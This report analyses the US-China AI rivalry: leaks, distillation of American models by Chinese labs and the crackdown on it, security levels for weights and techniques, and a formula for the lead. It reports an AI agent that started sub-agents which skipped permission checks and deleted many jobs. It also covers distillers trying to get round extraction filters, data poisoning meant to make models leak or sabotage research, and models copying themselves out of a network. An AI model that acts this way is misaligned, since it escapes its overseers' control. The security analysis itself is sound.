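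Aschenbrenner expected key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese government within two years. That period ended in June 2026, and there is no public evidence that they did. Ding took his files before the forecast, and the judge was not convinced that he meant them for the Chinese state. The distinction between company and state may matter less than it did at the trial, because, as Tromblay notes, a 2017 Chinese law requires all organisations to assist with intelligence work.

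The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the most successful thefts may never be discovered and others can take years to lead to charges. Prosecutors first charged Ding 22 months after his thefts began. At that pace, a theft that began in June 2025 would not lead to charges until April 2027. Hacking cases can take far longer. In 2018 the United States charged two hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security over a campaign that had started in 2006.

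Chinese models lag American ones by about as much as the difference in computing power would predict if laboratories in both countries knew the same techniques. Chinese laboratories therefore probably know most of what matters, but they could have learned it from papers, American products, their own research or theft. Training on the outputs of American models may also hide gaps in the laboratories' knowledge.

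The argument behind the forecast, that secrecy would put American laboratories years ahead, is easier to judge. Reasoning models are the most important result so far of reinforcement learning, one of the techniques Aschenbrenner had in mind. OpenAI did not publish its method for o1, but DeepSeek closely matched the model within four months and then published its own method. Better security would have done little to prevent this, because outsiders could infer the central idea from o1 itself. Aschenbrenner may still be right about techniques that nobody can infer from a product, and American laboratories may have some that outsiders don't know about.

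Theft may also have become more attractive since he wrote. Lohn argues that China had little reason to steal American AI until recently, when models began to give a real advantage in hacking and companies stopped releasing the best ones to everyone. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, Chinese laboratories could no longer study it by using it, as they had studied o1.

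## How much Chinese models gain from copying American outputs

If anyone can pay to use a model, a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a huge scale, and the available estimates suggest that it shortens the American lead by roughly three to six months. These estimates are rough because the effect of distillation is hard to separate from the other advantages of following a leader.

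### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and records the answers, with as much of the reasoning behind them as possible. The developer then trains its own model to predict these texts word by word, as it did earlier with internet text. The new texts demonstrate skills that the stronger model's maker paid a lot to develop. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a problem many times before it finds a solution, and the developer pays for every attempt, while a distiller pays only for one answer that contains the worked solution.

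CNAS (2026) points out that American servers produce the training examples, which frees Chinese laboratories' scarce chips for other uses. Distillation requires neither code nor weights, so the defences American companies have built against theft don't stop it. Once one Chinese laboratory's model has acquired a skill this way, other laboratories can distil the skill from that model.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect with its own models. It had R1 produce 800,000 examples and trained small open models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports that small models did better when trained on R1's examples than with reinforcement learning alone. But DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, whereas American companies hide their models' complete reasoning from customers.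 Bringing a large model close to the frontier also takes far more data.

### The scale of the copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). An exchange is one request and one answer. By September, the company had attributed more than 180 million exchanges over five months to five Chinese firms. The table shows the counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and daily averages calculated from them.

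| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic's total for DeepSeek looks small only because it covers two weeks. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train three versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training. Anthropic also names SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no counts for them. SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

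The number of exchanges overstates the number of training examples. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and Zhipu used most of its three million exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Only Anthropic can check the logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But other American companies report the same thing. OpenAI linked part of an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably distilled OpenAI's models to build V3 and R1, according to Mahmood's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026).

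The White House made the accusation official in an April 2026 memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He described "industrial-scale campaigns" but conceded that distilled models don't match the originals' full performance, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That explanation could be true even if Moonshot also trained on Claude's answers. Other Chinese responses defend distillation itself. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique, and the Communist Party's theory magazine,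 *Qiushi*, has rejected the charge that it is theft.

Lohn told Congress's China commission that it is uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright circumvention or economic espionage cover distillation. Senators introduced a bill in April to make distillation explicitly illegal.

### How many months it is worth

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which calculates that distillation cuts the US lead from about 13 months to 6.5, close to the lag researchers observe. According to ChinaTalk, the institute based this estimate on the little evidence that exists, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

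Both figures are uncertain. R1's small students were trained on complete reasoning, so they are a poor guide to what a very large model gains from partial transcripts. The 13 months depend on the compute ratio. At Pilz and Khan's ratio of 8 to 1, compute alone would account for the whole lag of about nine months (counting unreleased American models), leaving nothing for distillation to explain. If effective compute grows more slowly than the institute's figure implies, a 16-fold advantage could be worth up to 21 months, and the unexplained gap would be a year or more.

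Two other estimates don't start from the compute ratio, as far as is known. Saif Khan's view is that the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times reports a gap of three to six months, so this would add somewhat less than another three to six. Someone inside DeepSeek estimated that a complete block would widen the gap to nine months, from between three and six, according to SBS News' *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a South Korean summary of reporting by The Information. DeepSeek knows what distillation does for its own models, but only one unnamed source describes this estimate.

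ChinaTalk thinks that following a leader saves more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only part of the benefit. American laboratories pay high prices for new training tasks and specialised data, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely and cheaply a few months later, so a laboratory that waits can spend the savings on something else. It also knows which techniques have already worked. If these advantages together save more than 6.5 months and the true lag is about nine months, Chinese laboratories would be more than 15 months behind without them. Compute alone doesn't predict a gap that large, so better American techniques or researchers would have to explain the rest.

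Epoch AI doubts that either such spillovers or better Chinese engineering could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the effect of distillation is oversold. It says that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but not the main source of Chinese progress.

Mahmood argues that the pattern of releases is evidence of distillation. Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, about as long as it might take to collect a new model's outputs and train on them. But we would also expect a steady lag without any copying if compute grew at the same rate in both countries.

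Chinese models' pattern of skills is better evidence. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on programming and on agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese models come closest to American ones in the same areas. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, came first overall on a test of work in a computer terminal but trailed badly on scientific research. Copying need not be the whole explanation, because laboratories can also improve programming through their own reinforcement learning, in which a computer checks the answers automatically.

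### The crackdown of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI began to block distillation more aggressively in September. Anthropic mainly aims to protect Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than the final answers. Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts, requires some users to prove their identity and runs a two-stage filter that tries to detect attempts to extract reasoning. The filter wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

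In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data than before. Anthropic calls this early evidence, and it can't count copying it fails to detect. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI measured its own defences by having testers try to recover hidden reasoning, and that their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%.

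Even a 99% reduction, applied evenly to the 190 million exchanges in the table, would leave 1.9 million, and a 90% reduction would leave 19 million. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to train its small models, although those included full reasoning. Anthropic found that distillation can improve programming and reasoning considerably with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

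Programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a model works as a coding agent, the customer has to see the code it writes and the tools it uses. A Chinese laboratory can test which code works, train on that code and continue with its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

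The measures are costly for the companies that adopt them. Anthropic might give up about 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. It now charges for blocked requests, so distillers pay even when their attempts fail.

A company that strengthens its defences against copying may mostly shift the copying to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to distil hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's latest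 models instead. How much Chinese developers can copy may therefore depend more on the weakest defences among the leading American companies than on the strongest.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to deter distillation, even if they make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. A laboratory without enough chips for its own reinforcement learning has few alternatives, so it may accept the higher cost and the worse models. RAND published the paper in September, before Anthropic's October results, but the move to Gemini supports its conclusion. RAND thinks broader policy tools might be needed.

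### Signs in Chinese releases

The crackdown appears to have delayed Chinese models, but it is too early to tell whether it has made them worse. Zhipu had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5, with about three trillion weights, in November. An unnamed source told Reuters that the delay is partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that the new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. The Business Times reports that the safeguards have also slowed Moonshot. According to SBS News, employees of Chinese AI companies say it has become almost impossible to collect a top American model's full reasoning.

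On November 23, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights. If independent tests confirm this, it would be evidence that Chinese engineering can make up for some of the lost data.

Chan told VOA that American efforts to block distillation would hurt intermediate releases first, because they hamper post-training. He expects American limits on rented chips to affect flagship models, which rely on long pre-training runs. The two measures reinforce each other, since a laboratory that can't copy a skill needs more compute to develop it.

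Benchmarks can't yet show the effect of the crackdown. Tom's Hardware puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, but notes that the index recently changed its methods and that American models have improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was on the index by October, so most of its training data probably predates the crackdown. Even if Chinese progress had stopped in September, the lag could have grown by only about three months, and estimates of the lag for individual models are often less precise than that.

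### Whether a copier can overtake

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his AI staff in July 2026 not to distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so ByteDance could keep closing the gap that way but would find it hard to get ahead. AI Under Heaven reports that another motive was to avoid angering the White House, and that ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023.

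Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind without distillation. ByteDance has far more compute than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so his admission suggests that its rivals gain a lot from copying. Unlike the start-ups, ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a while because it earns money from other businesses.

The newsletter AI Under Heaven compares Chinese laboratories to Soviet chipmakers, whose government ordered them to copy American chips exactly. According to the historian Chris Miller, this kept them permanently in second place. But Chinese laboratories also do their own research, which they can combine with what they learn from several American models, and they can use the compute they save to pursue new ideas. One reader objected that China's solar and robotics industries had also started by following foreign companies cheaply before trying to pass them.

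If the American crackdown succeeds, more Chinese labs will have to develop skills themselves, as ByteDance has chosen to do. They will probably fall further behind at first, but they will also learn to work without imitating American models.

Copying could matter most if a Chinese laboratory distilled an American model able to build better versions of itself. AI Under Heaven argues that China would then never need to copy American models again. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories are less sure, because self-improvement may require sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation have never built.

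## What military-grade security requires and when it could be in place

Anthropic itself says that no leading AI developer can yet keep its models safe from a determined state. American laboratories might be able to protect their model weights against such a state in 2028 or 2029 if they start on the slowest steps now. Protecting their techniques will probably take longer. The threat is also growing, because theft becomes more attractive as companies close easier routes to their models, such as distillation. Anthropic makes this point in its latest risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is.

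### What each level demands

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for weights (WSL1 to WSL5) in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a matching scale for algorithmic insights (ISL1 to ISL5). The table shows which attacker each level should stop. The descriptions of attackers' resources come from a summary by Dean (2025) in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. The last column gives examples of the additional measures needed to protect insights.

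| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Extra measures for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000, several weeks | Encrypted disks, sharing only with teams that need to know |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
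| 4 | Leading state hackers in a standard operation | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people | Shielded rooms, two-person access, strict travel rules |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | Government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

For weights, the lower levels largely mean keeping the files in a few well-guarded places. At WSL2, weights stay on servers and never on laptops. WSL3 has to prevent theft by a company's own employees as well as by outsiders. Dean thinks the main difficulty is restricting the fast connections out of a data centre, through which someone could send terabytes. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks WSL3 into 262 specific controls, which a company could introduce within six to 12 months. The highest levels require isolating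 the weights from outside networks.

RAND defines level 5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attacker that level is meant to stop, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so even military-grade security does not guarantee protection.

### Why the top levels need isolation and vetted staff

A state's hackers may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, so a company can't repair them. At level 4, the company therefore removes as many ways into its systems as possible, until few enough remain for its staff to check each one, often by hand. It also builds protection for the most critical points into hardware instead of relying on software alone.

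The most detailed plan for level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories. Under the draft, researchers would develop models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in enclaves within that network. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing connection would slow down a thief who got past the other defenses.

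Such a limit can greatly slow a theft. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, and sending them at one megabit per second would take about 260 days. But a data centre that serves customers needs a much faster connection. If it sent out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, a thief who could use the whole connection would have the weights in about eight days. A strict limit therefore suits a research cluster better than one that serves the public.

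The limit also makes it harder to train one model across several sites, which have to exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry encrypted drives between sites, perhaps once a day, but they aren't sure this would work. They also aren't sure that any long-distance connection is safe from a state attacker, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers. That doubt has become more pressing since OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some widely used encryption.

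Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy can pick up outside the building, so the draft calls for shielded rooms built to the standard that American intelligence agencies use. Protecting techniques takes more of these rooms than protecting weights, because every conversation about the techniques has to happen in one. At ISL4, employees may not bring in outside devices or use AI coding assistants that run on someone else's servers. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. AI researchers would find this especially difficult, since they often need to combine ideas from different areas.

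Compartments limit what a spy can take but don't identify the spy. A company can interview applicants and their references and monitor how employees use its systems, but it lacks a government's legal powers and intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for level 5. In anonymous polls that Dean collected, security professionals mostly agreed that laboratories would need government help to reach that level.

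A state can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. ISL5 therefore requires separate purchasing channels for different compartments, so that one compromised supplier doesn't expose everything. An attacker could also plant text in training data that makes a model leak information or sabotage research. Under the draft standard, staff quarantine and screen outside data, but nobody yet has a screening method that works against a sophisticated attacker.

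### Why weights come first

Each insight level includes all the measures of the matching weight level, so a laboratory can't reach ISL5 before WSL5. But it can secure its weights much sooner than its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

Under Dean's definitions, a spy has to extract about two terabytes a month to steal a model within two months. To steal recent techniques, the spy needs only one kilobyte, a tenth of the ten most important kilobytes that the laboratory produced in the past month. That is two billion times less data, little enough for an employee to memorize. Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading American laboratory had broad access to such information, and expected the number to reach 2,000 in 2026.

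With so many people, a laboratory would almost certainly employ a spy. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of an American laboratory's privileged staff are leaking secrets to China, either as spies or under coercion. This is roughly the rate among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. If these risks are independent across people, the chance of at least one leaker is 99% in a group of 1,000, 63% in a group of 200 and 39% in a group of 100. Aschenbrenner thought that only a few dozen people needed to know exactly how a breakthrough works. In a group of 36, the chance would still be 17%. Better vetting could lower the rate, but a single leaker may be enough to give China the secrets.

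Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to protect their techniques first, because a technique stays useful longer than a model, but they are securing model weights first. Until they secure the techniques too, a rival can keep learning how to build its own models, though it still needs the chips to build them. A laboratory that somehow secured its techniques first would still risk a more sudden loss, because a thief could run the finished model immediately and also learn some of the techniques from its weights. The case for securing weights first gets stronger as models come closer to doing AI research themselves.

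### Where American laboratories stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, citing security assessments, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below level 3. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

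Anthropic's August risk report is compatible with this. It says the company's protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that exploit unknown software flaws. The company believes no other leading developer can stop those attackers either. The report lists ten controls to protect model weights. For example, two people must approve access, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version.

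Two incidents in the report show how hard even level 3 is to achieve. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They did not reach any model weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. In the other incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out from the missing jobs, not from its monitoring.

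The company has since spent heavily on security. In a campaign that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default. At the end of November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has also built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its techniques.

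Outsiders can't check much of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The post accepts that some delay is real, because Anthropic had already told investors about one in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

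OpenAI has disclosed less about its security. In 2025 it began keeping internal systems offline unless staff had explicit approval to connect them, and it limited employees to projects they were cleared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. The Financial Times ratings don't cover Google. Dean thought in 2025 that Google might already have reached WSL3, because it was an established technology company rather than a start-up.

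These ratings concern weights. The laboratories' protection of techniques is harder to rate because they have adopted individual measures from several levels. OpenAI's biometric access controls resemble an ISL4 measure, and its restriction of projects to cleared employees resembles ISL3's compartments. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that Anthropic has searched its offices for hidden surveillance devices. But the levels are cumulative, and a biometric lock does little to protect a method if a researcher can describe it to a friend at another company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers have probably reached ISL1 or ISL2.

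### When level 5 could be in place

Dean's April 2025 forecast has been fairly accurate so far. He expected American laboratories to stay at WSL2 until 2026 and then move to WSL3, as their models became useful for AI research. They have nearly reached WSL3. He also expected little progress on techniques during 2026.

The next steps in his forecast depend on China stealing the weights of the best American model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and starts a top-priority effort that takes laboratories from WSL3 to WSL5 in about 12 months, reaching WSL5 around the end of 2027. Protection of techniques reaches level 5 only in 2028. By then AI does most of the research, so the leading laboratory can cut the number of people with access to about 100, move them to isolated sites and use AI systems to monitor them.

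Twelve months is a short time for such a change, and Dean assumes both superhuman AI and a government that treats the task as an emergency. If that effort began today, his schedule would put WSL5 in December 2027, but there is no sign of such an effort. One of the polls he cites suggests that reaching level 5 would take more than six months even with the highest level of government help.

Other sources give later dates. The SL5 Task Force's goal is for laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development, which would mean 2029 if counted from RAND's 2024 report.

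The slowest steps are the ones that a company can't speed up by hiring more programmers:

- Secure buildings need special construction and official approval, which can take years.
- AI chips need new security features. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to help protect what is in their memory, and commercial security designs don't try to stop someone with physical access. New features take years to develop, and a laboratory has to ask for them while the designers are still planning the chip.
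- Staff need thorough vetting. A laboratory has to build up an organisation to do this, or get access to the government's.
- Suppliers need checking, down to the makers of individual components.

Some of this work can start before anyone decides to adopt level 5. A laboratory could build its next data centre to the stricter standard, for example, and run it normally until the need arises. This is the Task Force's strategy. The draft standard acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others. If nobody builds such facilities in the next year or so, 2028 will no longer be a realistic date for level 5.

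The models that most need this protection may arrive before it does. According to the draft standard of March 2026, OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and Amodei has said that AI able to build its own successor may be only one or two years away. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concludes that, on the current course, level 5 will probably come too late for these models.

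It is harder to say when techniques could be secured. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating them completely may be impossible. A laboratory may never reach ISL5 as long as hundreds of people need to know how the best models work, and Dean's date of 2028 depends on AI replacing most of those people.

### AI that finds software flaws

AI has become very good at finding the kind of flaw that state hackers rely on. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to about 50 partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It is also using Claude to write replacements for outside software it depends on, which would leave attackers fewer suppliers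 to compromise.

AI helps attackers too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state hackers had over individuals. In RAND's levels, an attacker with a million dollars has about ten skilled people. If AI lets those ten do the work of 100, they become the kind of attacker that level 4 is meant to stop, and level 3 no longer protects a laboratory from them. Laboratories therefore have to keep improving their security to stay at the same level.

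American laboratories can defend themselves with their strongest models before anyone else has access to them, and can change their own code as soon as they find a flaw. But an attacker needs only one flaw they have missed, and Anthropic expects models' capabilities to improve faster than defences. Anthropic's computing capacity is also spreading across providers, some with weaker security than others. Fixing software doesn't stop a bribed employee or a hidden microphone, so AI probably helps more with protecting weights than with protecting techniques.

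The laboratories' own AI agents are a new kind of insider. They work with sensitive code and data and may act in ways nobody intended. Thiergart and colleagues note that many defences against spies also work against such agents. An isolated network, for example, makes it harder for a spy to copy a model elsewhere and for the model to copy itself.

### What secrecy costs

Military-grade security would slow research because researchers would lose some of their tools, wait for approval of their code and talk to fewer colleagues. At ISL5, the security rules still apply when systems fail, even if work has to stop. Amodei considers even Anthropic's six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

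Laboratories could also lose staff, as the AI Futures Project pointed out. Foreign researchers would be especially affected, because the US government generally gives security clearances only to citizens. Many top AI researchers come from China, so strict clearance rules could remove many of the people on whom the American lead depends, who could then take what they know to a rival.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a laboratory's models are dangerous. ISL4 includes company review of publications, and an isolated site admits few visitors. Yet outside scrutiny can improve security. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. At level 5, evaluators would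 also need the same vetting as employees, and each would be another person who could leak secrets.

The experts in RAND's study broadly agreed that stopping a state attacker requires strong, expensive measures, but they disagreed about whether the protection is worth the price. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were. Whether such measures are worthwhile depends on what the company is protecting. Years of construction might be justified to protect a model that can do AI research, but hardly to protect a technique that rivals will discover within four months.

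### Why companies underinvest

A laboratory that adopts level 5 pays the full cost and loses time to its competitors, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. If China steals a model, every American laboratory loses part of its lead and the government faces a stronger rival, but the laboratory it was stolen from may go on selling it. A single laboratory therefore has too little reason to pay for the protection that would be best for the country.

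Arnold makes this argument against people who believe companies will protect their models out of self-interest. Anthropic's behaviour supports it to some extent. Its earlier safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, it argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version recommends RAND's level 4 to the whole industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors.

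But companies have reasons to invest in security up to a point, as Anthropic's spending in 2026 shows, and even partial security is useful. RAND (2024) listed several measures that were feasible within a year but not yet widely used, such as keeping copies of the weights on fewer systems and letting fewer people use them. The 262 controls for level 3 address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. According to RAND, the leading states can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A laboratory at level 4 would probably stop most standard operations and force China to use one of its few top-priority ones.

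This reply is strongest for ordinary models and techniques. China has little reason to spend a billion dollars on something it could get from a published paper or copy from a model's outputs within months. But if a model could automate AI research, Beijing would probably make stealing it a top priority, and level 4 security would not be enough.

### What the US government has done

The US government has so far published advice on AI security rather than binding rules. In August 2026 the standards agency NIST released a draft on protecting AI data centres, as President Trump's AI Action Plan had requested. Its recommendations include strict checks on users and devices, and chips that keep data encrypted while processing it. The draft is voluntary, but government contracts often include NIST's advice, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law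 firm Wiley.

The draft covers the computing systems but leaves out buildings, staff and the supply chain, the parts of level 5 that take the longest to put in place. NIST plans to cover them in a related project. An executive order of June 2 asks companies to let the government examine powerful models up to 30 days before release, though companies can refuse. These examinations may show officials which models are worth stealing, but they don't make the models harder to steal.

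RAND studied how the government enforces security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries and concluded that a working system needs a capable agency, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties. For AI laboratories, the United States has only the beginnings of clear requirements and none of the other three. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that laboratories should "be required to do a lot more". Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies to assess their security before training a new frontier model and allow regulators to stop the training if the risk was too high.

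Others want the government to do more of the work itself. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security experts with the laboratories. Either proposal would address the market failure directly, because the public would pay for protection that benefits it. Help with clearances would be especially valuable, because a company can't buy access to the government's intelligence files the way it can buy a shielded building.

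### China's own secrecy

China has also begun to guard its AI, although its laboratories still publish much of their work. The government has reportedly advised AI specialists not to travel to the United States or its allies unless they have to. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These rules make it harder for American companies to recruit Chinese researchers or learn from them in conversation, but they don't protect methods that DeepSeek publishes.

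In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need a licence to install restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the government adopts a final list.

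The exemptions suggest that Beijing wants the power to hold back particular technologies without giving up the popularity of Chinese open models. Dean similarly expected China to keep sharing its methods while it was behind, because Chinese laboratories gained more from one another's ideas than American laboratories could learn from them. He forecast that in 2027 China would catch up by stealing a model, then restrict and monitor its researchers so quickly that its techniques would briefly be more secure than America's. The Chinese government already controls its researchers' passports, so it could probably impose such rules faster than American companies could, but Chinese laboratories would then lose much of the benefit of learning from one another.

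## How production, leakage and timing together set the lead

If American laboratories kept every new technique from their Chinese rivals for a month longer, their lead would usually grow by less than half a month. The lead depends on the chip advantage, the speed of leaks and the date at which AI progress becomes decisive, and a small extension of the compute formula can combine all three.

### Adding a delay to the formula

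The compute formula assumed that both countries know the same techniques. Suppose instead that each technique reaches the follower only after a delay. The follower then has fewer chips and also runs them with out-of-date algorithms:

lead in years = (ln(compute ratio) + delay in years × ln(yearly algorithmic gain)) / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

The numerator is the follower's total deficit in effective compute, and the denominator is how fast the follower makes it up. If the compute ratio is 10, and each year compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, the lead is about 10 months with no delay, about 13 months with a six-month delay and about 15 months with a 12-month delay.

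A month of secrecy adds about 12 days to the lead (ln(3) / ln(15), or 0.41 months). It adds less than a month because the follower makes up for missing techniques partly with new chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the yearly algorithmic gain, all between about three and four times. If the gain is fourfold, a month of secrecy adds 14 days. It would add more than half a month only if algorithms improved faster than the supply of compute grew.

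The formula assumes that the follower invents nothing itself. American secrecy about a technique delays Chinese researchers only until they find it on their own. They may also have techniques that American laboratories lack. If those made Chinese chips twice as productive, the lead would shrink by three months.

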